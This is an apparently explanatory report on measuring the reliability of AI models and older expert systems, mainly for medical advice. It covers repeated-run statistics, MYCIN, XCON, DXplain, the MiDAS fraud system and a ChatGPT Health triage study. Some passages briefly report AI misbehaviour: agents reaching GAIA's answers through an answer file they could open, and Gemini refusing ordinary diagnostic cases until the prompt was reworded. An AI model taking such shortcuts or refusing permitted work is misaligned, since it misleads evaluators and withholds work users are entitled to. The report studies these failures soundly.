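A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one run per case is not enough. If an adviser succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Real runs are not independent, because some questions are harder than others. An adviser that always answers 90% of the questions correctly and always fails on the other 10% has a 90% average, and it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the questions. For advisers with a 90% average, the share of questions with eight straight successes can be anywhere between 43% and 90%, depending on whether the failures are spread evenly across the questions or concentrated on a few.

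Li and colleagues measured the spread by running 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would probably not have passed any task all 20 times. GPT-5.4 has nearly the same average, but it passed some attempts and failed others on twice as many tasks. A firm could give its staff the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never completed, but GPT-5.4's failures are harder to plan for. These were administrative tasks with a simulated customer or employee, so the figures do not carry over to medical or legal advice, though the pattern may well do so.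 *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that half of the 24 tasks that were passed at least once were also failed at least once.

Repeated runs cannot replace new cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average score over *M* tasks with *N* runs each as

> (*v* + *q*/*N*)/*M*

where *v* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *q* is the average variance between runs of one task. More runs shrink *q*/*N* but leave *v* untouched. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error of the average was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, which made the result look about three times as precise as it was. The rule of three has the same weakness. A thousand questions asked 30 times each are not 30,000 cases, and for questions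 outside the thousand, the bound may be no better than 3 in 1,000.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues based their measures of reliability on what standards in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have in common. They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics that each run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count |
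|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs of one task: the outcome, the kinds of action, their order, and the cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Stated confidence against results: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How many tasks involve a broken rule, and how severe the violations are |

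Discrimination is measured over pairs of one success and one failure. It is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. The imaginary Adviser B was well calibrated but had no discrimination. The Brier score here is one minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The squared term is 0.81 for a failure at 90% confidence and 0.36 for a failure at 60%. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

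The 15 models attempted 165 research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages results from the two benchmarks and reports accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. More accurate agents are usually more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.9, but an agent that is ten points more accurate typically scores only about 0.03 higher on reliability. Some of the correlation comes from how reliability is scored, since an agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

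Consistency of outcome follows a different pattern. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and the least accurate one scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because this score also rewards consistent failure. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) counts only consistent success. When models had to complete a task in all five attempts, the leading models' success rates fell 1.8 to 3.8 points below their averages, while the rate for the small gpt-5.4-mini fell 26.3 points. Consistent success therefore seems to improve with capability, at least on some structured tasks. Consistency also varies with the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

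Calibration has improved more than discrimination, which has not improved noticeably on GAIA and is worse in some of the latest models. Newer models break fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation. But with only 26 tasks, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a violation would be 11% even if a model broke no rules.

The final version of the study corrects the preprint that appeared earlier in 2026. The preprint's range of 30% to 75% for consistency of outcome is out of date, because the old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues also added four newer models and blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file containing the answer in a folder the agent could open. The gap between accuracy and reliability remained. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their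 predecessors. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the objection that high enough accuracy would make separate measures of reliability unnecessary. They reply that high-stakes work without supervision would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They admit that a straight-line projection has agents reaching full reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.999% accuracy would take 300,000 test cases without an error.

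*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms deciding whether to use an agent keep the metrics separate and set a minimum for each before testing starts. A firm that sees the results first may be tempted to choose minimums that its preferred model meets.

### Testing rules branch by branch

Engineers can test an expert system one rule at a time, which a neural network does not allow. MYCIN's Rule 037, for example, has four conditions. If each is either true or false, an engineer can run all 16 combinations and know exactly what the rule does. The same facts always lead to the same conclusion, so each combination needs only one run. Testing a whole rule base is harder, because 30 yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations. Engineers can still check each rule, and the chains that link it to others, without trying every possible patient.

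No such check will find a missing rule. If the rules never mention pregnancy, the system can pass a test of every branch and still recommend a drug that harms the fetus. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, but the specification may not match the world. To learn how often the rules fail to cover a patient, a hospital needs a representative sample of patients, and the rule of three applies to that sample as it does to a network's test cases.

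### What a model update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

If a provider silently replaces the model behind a medical chatbot after a hospital has tested it on 30,000 cases, none of those cases tested the new model. The old results are still some evidence about it if the two models are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. When somebody edits an expert system, an engineer can list the changed rules and retest the conclusions that depend on them. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so an engineer cannot narrow down what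 to retest in this way.

A provider's good record gives only limited assurance about its next version. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* products so far have met a standard, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four good versions, that is 5/6, or 83%. A quick retest also gives limited assurance, since 300 cases without a failure support a bound of only 1 in 100 on the failure rate. A customer who does not know about the update has no reason to retest at all.

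A hospital can ask its provider to keep the model version unchanged, or to give notice before any change. Either way, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because the databases and documents an agent relies on change even when the model does not. In medicine, a new treatment guideline can make last year's correct answer wrong, so the hospital has to update its answer key before it repeats the test.

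## The record of rule-based expert systems

Engineers can check an expert system one rule at a time, but systems that passed every check have still given worse advice than a person, cost too much to keep current, or gone unused. The best expert systems matched specialists within a narrow subject, but their owners had much more trouble extending the rules, keeping them up to date and fitting them into other people's work.

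### MYCIN against human prescribers

MYCIN's first formal evaluation, on blood infections, gave encouraging results, but it was not blinded, so the judges could have been biased. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) corrected this in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's files. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student received the same written summaries. All nine had to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. The treatment the hospital had actually given served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

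Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote their own recommendations and rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most judges | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
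| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 (mean 4.4) | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good (*p* < 0.01), but one of the ten was a student who scored 30%, so this is weak evidence that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The 80 ratings also come from only ten patients. MYCIN's drugs covered the organism in all ten cases, but ten successes in ten cases are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The results suggest that MYCIN was roughly as good as Stanford's specialists at this task.

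MYCIN's winning score was only 65%, but much of the shortfall came from disagreement among the judges. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed only penicillin, as four of the judges had done. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated the prescription unacceptable. Anyone who grades a language model's medical advice faces the same difficulty.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's builders had always intended to test it on hospital wards, but *Major Lessons from This Work* records that they never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly mundane reasons. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics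 and had little reason to put up with this. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, and money for extending the rules was hard to find.

Active work on the program stopped in 1978. Within five years its knowledge of antibiotics was badly out of date, because a new generation of drugs had changed the treatment of several common infections.

The same group applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, a program that helped doctors follow experimental cancer treatments. It replaced a paper form that the doctors already had to fill in. Using it took five to seven minutes, and they could enter facts in any order. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. MYCIN's evaluation used written cases and provided no evidence about whether patients would have done better.

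### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

XCON did a humbler task but was used far more. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers in parts, so a customer had to order every cable, connection and piece of software separately, and salespeople often got the list wrong. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON, first called R1, which completed each order and worked out where the parts should go. Digital put it into use in 1980. By 1986 it had about 2,500 rules, had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. The savings came from quicker assembly, more satisfied customers and fewer free parts sent to correct mistakes.

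If that accuracy held throughout, XCON got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong. Digital could tolerate this because a missing cable is soon noticed and cheap to replace. A hospital could not accept the same error rate in emergency advice, so XCON's success is better evidence that Digital chose a suitable task than that rules are safe in medicine.

Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Carnegie Mellon delivered XCON with about 750 rules, and Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of the university's help, before they could maintain it themselves. To avoid repeating the experience, Digital set up a training programme of a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

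*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about twelve every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it. The effort was evidently still worthwhile, since in 1989 XCON had more than 10,000 rules and Digital estimated that such systems saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

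Rules were supposed to make expert systems easy to change. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) considered direct programming in Lisp, the usual language of early AI, appropriate when the knowledge base was small and seldom changed. Editing one rule at a time worked reasonably well in MYCIN, which had about 500 rules. Digital had thousands, and no one there knew enough about the products to maintain them all, so the company had to divide the rules into modules for different specialists.

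Organising a system's knowledge better can reduce the burden of maintaining it. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a system for ordering telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as Digital's. PROSE stored most of its knowledge as descriptions of products instead of free-standing rules, and its software flagged many contradictions in the descriptions before anyone used them. With a little help, product experts could read and correct the descriptions. But the engineers could not control when products changed, and a system that had not been updated could not produce a valid order for a new product.

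### Brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is brittle if it performs well on cases that its rules cover and badly on cases just outside them, often without warning. The computer scientist John McCarthy told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the liquid around a fetus in the womb. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN accepted this. The program had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which stopped it from pursuing pointless questions, but evidently nobody had written a rule to connect amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

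McCarthy was trying to trick the program, but users without medical training, including one of its builders, hit similar faults by accident. MYCIN relied on a cooperative user who knew medicine. A current language model would almost certainly flag the amniotic fluid, because its training text covers pregnancy as well as infections. This breadth is the main advantage of language models over expert systems when laypeople ask the questions.

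MYCIN was quite robust within its subject. Its builders wrote overlapping rules so that one missing or mistaken finding would seldom change the conclusion. In one of the ten meningitis cases, a purplish rash suggested a particular bacterium. Yu and colleagues say that MYCIN would have treated the patient for it even if the doctor had overlooked the rash, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also suggested that bacterium. The exact certainty factors also mattered little, so an expert who hesitated between 0.7 and 0.8 could enter either.

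The obvious way to reduce brittleness is to add rules, but someone has to extract them from experts. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. MYCIN's builders found it useless to ask physicians to state everything they knew. Physicians did better when they discussed a particular patient and criticised the program's conclusion, so the knowledge base grew case by case. The first version of a rule was often too general, and nobody noticed until a case exposed the problem. The project had no tool for reconciling the different concepts experts used, and instead made one person responsible for keeping the rules consistent. The builders also tried to let experts enter knowledge without a specialist programmer translating it, but largely failed.

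Because of these limits, MYCIN's builders recommended the method for problems with a fixed list of possible answers, a limited vocabulary, and a scope narrow enough for people to write the rules in a reasonable time. MYCIN's list had 120 organisms. A service that invites any health question from the public meets none of these conditions. Training a neural network avoids the slow work of writing rules, but nobody has checked the network's knowledge item by item.

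### Alerts that stop working and alerts that doctors ignore

Hospitals eventually adopted written rules on a large scale, as alerts in electronic patient records. A typical rule warns a doctor that two drugs interact or that a test is overdue. In *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (2016), Adam Wright and colleagues described four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule, which reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking the heart drug amiodarone, stopped working because the drug's code changed in another system and the rule still used the old one. A second alert, for lead screening in children, stopped after somebody edited its rule by mistake. A software upgrade set off many false alerts, and a fault in an outside drug classification led another rule to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one.

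In the same study's survey, 93% of the chief medical information officers who replied had experienced at least one such malfunction. The amiodarone rule was readable, but its text looked as sensible after the failure as before. Doctors also see no sign that an alert is missing. To catch such faults, a hospital has to track how often each alert appears and investigate sudden changes, which is the same kind of monitoring that an opaque model needs.

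Alerts that work as designed may still have little effect if they interrupt people too often. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these decisions were probably right, since a simple rule about two drugs ignores much of what the doctor knows about the patient. But a doctor who dismisses most alerts may well dismiss an important one.

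### MiDAS: written rules that decided alone

Doctors can ignore a bad alert, but between October 2013 and August 2015 the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made findings of fraud against unemployment claimants without human review. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, reports that, according to claimants, MiDAS cross-checked records and applied "income-spreading" rules, which treat earnings from part of a period as if the worker had earned them evenly throughout.

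Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no income. A rule that spreads her $6,500 evenly over all 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so she appears to have concealed $500 in each of the eight weeks. A person can find the fault in this rule by working through one example, without knowing anything about neural networks.

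MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion. If she did not respond or chose any affirmative answer, the system automatically found her guilty of fraud. Her benefits stopped at once, and the agency could demand a penalty of four times the disputed sum and take it from her wages and tax refunds.

In those two years the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found that 93% were wrong. That rate applies only to the reviewed fraud findings, not to MiDAS's handling of claims in general. Counts of the victims vary. According to Government Technology, the agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period without human backup, and was still reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff were involved. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance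 Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives a total of about 40,000, which probably includes some of those later cases. The error rate was lower where staff were involved, but still significant.

Some of those accused lost their homes or went bankrupt. When they appealed, Carr writes, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. Readable rules protect people only if somebody with the knowledge and power to object reads them. MYCIN could show a doctor the rule behind each question, but MiDAS's questionnaire did not show the reason to the person who could most easily have corrected it.

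The federal appeal court let a claim against agency officials go ahead, holding that new technology did not excuse them from giving people notice and a hearing before taking their property. Other claimants sued the agency in state court over the same practices, and their case reached the Michigan Supreme Court as *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). By then agency staff had to review every accusation of fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) nevertheless quotes a lawyer who was still getting daily calls about similar problems.

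### DXplain against two language models

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compares DXplain, a surviving expert system, with two language models. DXplain dates from the 1980s, and its makers at Massachusetts General Hospital have extended it ever since. In the first half of 2024 they tested it against ChatGPT running GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases, based on real patients, that three academic medical centres had written more than 20 years earlier. As far as Feldman and colleagues could establish, nobody had published the cases, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data.

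DXplain ranks diseases by the combined weight of the evidence, with some preference for common ones, rather than chaining if-then rules as MYCIN did. Its knowledge base has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases, a vocabulary of more than 6,100 findings, and hundreds of thousands of entries describing how they are related. A finding can count for or against a disease, so a missing symptom lowers the disease's rank, whereas a strict rule with an unmet condition would contribute nothing. Doctors can click on a diagnosis to see which findings support it. Comparing DXplain with opaque networks therefore tests them against a readable, hand-built knowledge base, and provides little evidence about pure if-then rules.

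Each system produced a list of up to 25 possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the right one was on it.

| System | On the list, with laboratory data | On the list, without | In the first five, with laboratory data | In the first five, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 72% (26 of 36) | 56% (20) | 39% | 28% |
| DXplain, relevant findings only | 64% (23) | 50% (18) | 39% | 28% |
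| GPT-4 | 64% (23) | 42% (15) | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 58% (21) | 39% (14) | 22% | 28% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Without laboratory data, the *p*-values were 0.09 against GPT-4 and 0.08 against Gemini. With laboratory data, they were 0.36 and 0.19. A *p*-value of 0.09 means that if two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. DXplain with all findings was ahead on nearly every measure, but this adds little evidence that it is better, because every measure used the same 36 patients.

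The evidence for a difference between DXplain and GPT-4 is weak. Across all versions of the test combined, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in seven cases that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 listed it in four that DXplain missed. If a fair coin decided each of these 11 cases, a split at least this uneven would occur 55% of the time. The researchers would have needed about 340 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight percentage points between systems that disagreed this often.

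The way the researchers prepared the cases probably helped DXplain. It cannot accept ordinary text, so six physicians marked up the findings, with three reading each case, and two members of the DXplain team translated the results into its vocabulary. The language models received the full text without such help. Feldman and colleagues say that doctors currently enter only the findings they consider relevant. Used that way, with laboratory data, DXplain tied with GPT-4. Its better score came from entering all the findings, which a future link to electronic records might do automatically. DXplain's knowledge base also contained all 36 correct diagnoses, so the test could not measure how it performs when a patient's disease is missing from it.

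GPT-4's score seems to depend heavily on the details of the test. According to Feldman and colleagues, Rutledge gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the right diagnosis among its first six suggestions 61% of the time. In Feldman and colleagues' own test, it was among the first five only 36% of the time. The extra place on the list is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Wording may explain some of it, since a model asked for at least 25 diseases may order them differently from one asked for six. Gemini was also sensitive to wording. Halfway through the cases, it replied that it was only a language model and could not answer, and it resumed when the researchers changed the opening of the prompt.

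DXplain's failures were easier to explain. It missed nine cases in every version of the test, and its developers could trace reasons in the knowledge base. In one case, a patient with a torn aorta had had chest pain for three weeks, and DXplain counted that duration too heavily against the diagnosis. In another, its profile of a blood disorder omitted a characteristic protein. An editor can correct both entries. Other cases had mostly vague findings such as fever and anaemia, which led DXplain to favour common diseases over the patient's rare one. Changing that preference might help those patients but make DXplain less accurate for the larger number with common diseases.

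Some evidence also suggests that such systems help the people who use them. In the study for which the 36 cases were written, students, residents and senior doctors consulted two earlier decision-support systems. Their lists of diagnoses improved afterwards, and the students gained most. Feldman and colleagues did not repeat this part of the experiment with language models, and the models they did test have been superseded several times since March 2024. We therefore cannot tell from DXplain's small lead whether it would beat a current model. A fair comparison would need several hundred unpublished cases, including some outside DXplain's knowledge base, and would take the physicians' time into account.

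## Tests of models on medical cases

The 36 cases in the DXplain comparison were unpublished, but most tests of language models use questions available online. The most common tests are medical licensing examinations, which leading models now pass so easily that hospitals can no longer use the scores to choose between them.

### Examination scores near the ceiling

MedQA is a standard set of 1,273 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. GPT-4 answered 86.1% of them correctly in 2023, just below the expert score of 87%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the best four scored between 94.0% and 94.7%. Chance can move each of these scores by more than a point, so the results don't show which of the four is best. The four included GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July, but the study did not test any GPT-6,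 Claude or Gemini models. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports a similar tie on the Japanese national medical examination, where GPT-5 and three competing models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%.

A model can get a multiple-choice question right because it knows the medicine, because the options contain clues, or because it saw the question in training. To measure the effect of the options, Nananukul and Kejriwal hid them and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare the free-text answers with the key. Average accuracy across twelve models and three question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses explain only about 12 points of the drop, since a model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 50.9 + 49.1/4 = 63.2%. The other 19 points must come from clues in the options or from strict marking. Some questions have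 several defensible answers until the options narrow them down, so 50.9% probably understates what the models know. The 82.3% figure overstates how the models would do in a consultation, where they would not be given a list of options that includes the right answer.

To check for memorised questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. Every model scored higher on questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. But each model correctly answered at least 56% of all the questions without being able to reconstruct them, compared with at most 25% that it both reconstructed and answered correctly. Memory therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the scores, although a model may have seen a question that it cannot reconstruct.

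Language models also tend to fail on the same questions, as separately written programs did in earlier experiments. All twelve models in the study missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions. Independent failures would almost certainly not have produced such an overlap, though some of the 107 may have faulty answer keys. A majority vote of all twelve models was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best single model.

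### Changing the question

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. The medical problems were unchanged, so a model that had really worked out the answers should have rejected the remaining options.

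All six models did worse on the altered test. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also learn from exams to pick the best available option, and no doctors took the altered test for comparison. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found a substantial drop for most models when none of the listed answers was right. A clinic that asks a model to choose from a fixed list runs the same risk whenever the right answer is missing from the list.

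Models are also sensitive to what a user adds later in a conversation. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, two GPT-4.1 models and two versions of Google's MedGemma on medical licensing questions, then added misleading context in follow-up messages. On average, each model's accuracy fell by more than 30% of its original level, which would take a model from 90% to below 63%. These models date from 2025, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

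### From first suspicions to final diagnosis

Doctors seldom start with all the facts. They draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain what they know so far, and order tests to narrow it down. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published cases. To follow the sequence doctors use, they released each case in stages and asked about the differential diagnosis, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment, and some miscellaneous questions. They ran each model on every case three times, and medical students marked the answers.

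The models were good at the end of the process and weak at the start. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release on the study, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. On the differential diagnosis, the share of answers that were not fully correct often exceeded 80%. (The press release says that this was true of all the models, but the article says only "often".)

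The 80% failure rate reflects strict scoring, in which an answer failed if it missed any right option or included any wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The models' answers must often have been close, since their average accuracy on the differential diagnosis was only about 8 points below their accuracy on choosing tests. The failure rate alone cannot establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models settle on a single answer too early, because a list that is too long fails in the same way as one that is too short.

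The overall scores, from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4, are also easy to misread. They are not shares of right answers. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in the five areas as a five-sided figure and divided its area by that of a perfect figure, which amounts to

> score = (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁)/5

where *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the five accuracies. A model that is right 90% of the time in every area scores 81%. Average accuracy in the study ran from 81% to 90%, and it ranked the models in almost the same order as the new score.

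Rao and colleagues turned off web search and any optional reasoning settings, so users of the same models would probably have got better results. They did not test doctors. The cases came from a public website, which may have helped the models.

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared seven language models with Exomiser, an established conventional diagnostic program, on 5,213 published cases of rare genetic disease. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model. This sample is much larger than DXplain's 36 cases. However, the researchers generated the prompts from coded lists of symptoms, which suit Exomiser better than they suit a model trained on ordinary text.

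### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Laypeople often need to know how soon to see a doctor more than which disease they might have. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its advice on how soon to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). According to their log, the service was running on a version of GPT-5 mini.

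The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and pulse. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, covering every combination of four details: the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played the symptoms down, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This produced 960 prompts, each given in a new conversation.

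The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians had set the correct levels from published guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and 96% of the answers to these were acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues report the following results for the other half:

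| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | n/a | 65% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | n/a |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the last row. The 52% is 33 of 64 answers to four vignettes about two patients, one with asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. All 33 wrong answers were C, and 28 of them were about the patient with asthma.

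In the asthma vignette with measurements, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient can breathe out at only 62% of their best speed and has slightly raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues consider a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often wrote that the attack needed prompt treatment, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

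A reviewer objected that four vignettes were too few to support the main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Including these answers lowers the under-triage rate to 33 out of 192, or 17%. Neither this rate nor the original one estimates how many emergencies the service misses among its users, because both depend on which diseases the researchers chose. The 16 variants add little evidence because, as the same reviewer noted, they mostly left the outcome unchanged.

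The relatives' remarks had an effect only in the borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable. ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its usual one in 3.3% of answers without such a remark and in 13.3% of answers with one. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 were less urgent and 19 more urgent, so the remarks seem to have made the advice less stable without clearly making it less urgent. Almost all the changed answers were still acceptable. In the clear cases that called for care within two days or sooner, the under-triage rate was 17.9% without a remark and 13.4% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

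The stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones, and the difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette.

The clearest failure of robustness was in a separate safety feature, a banner that gives the number of a suicide crisis line. One scenario described a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results, although the results were irrelevant to the patient's risk. Across seven such scenarios, each with and without measurements, it appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

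An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today, a British publication for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The first objection is reasonable, because few patients ask for a single-letter answer and forbid the model to ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues confirm that they tried no other wording of the prompt.

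### The same emergencies in four formats

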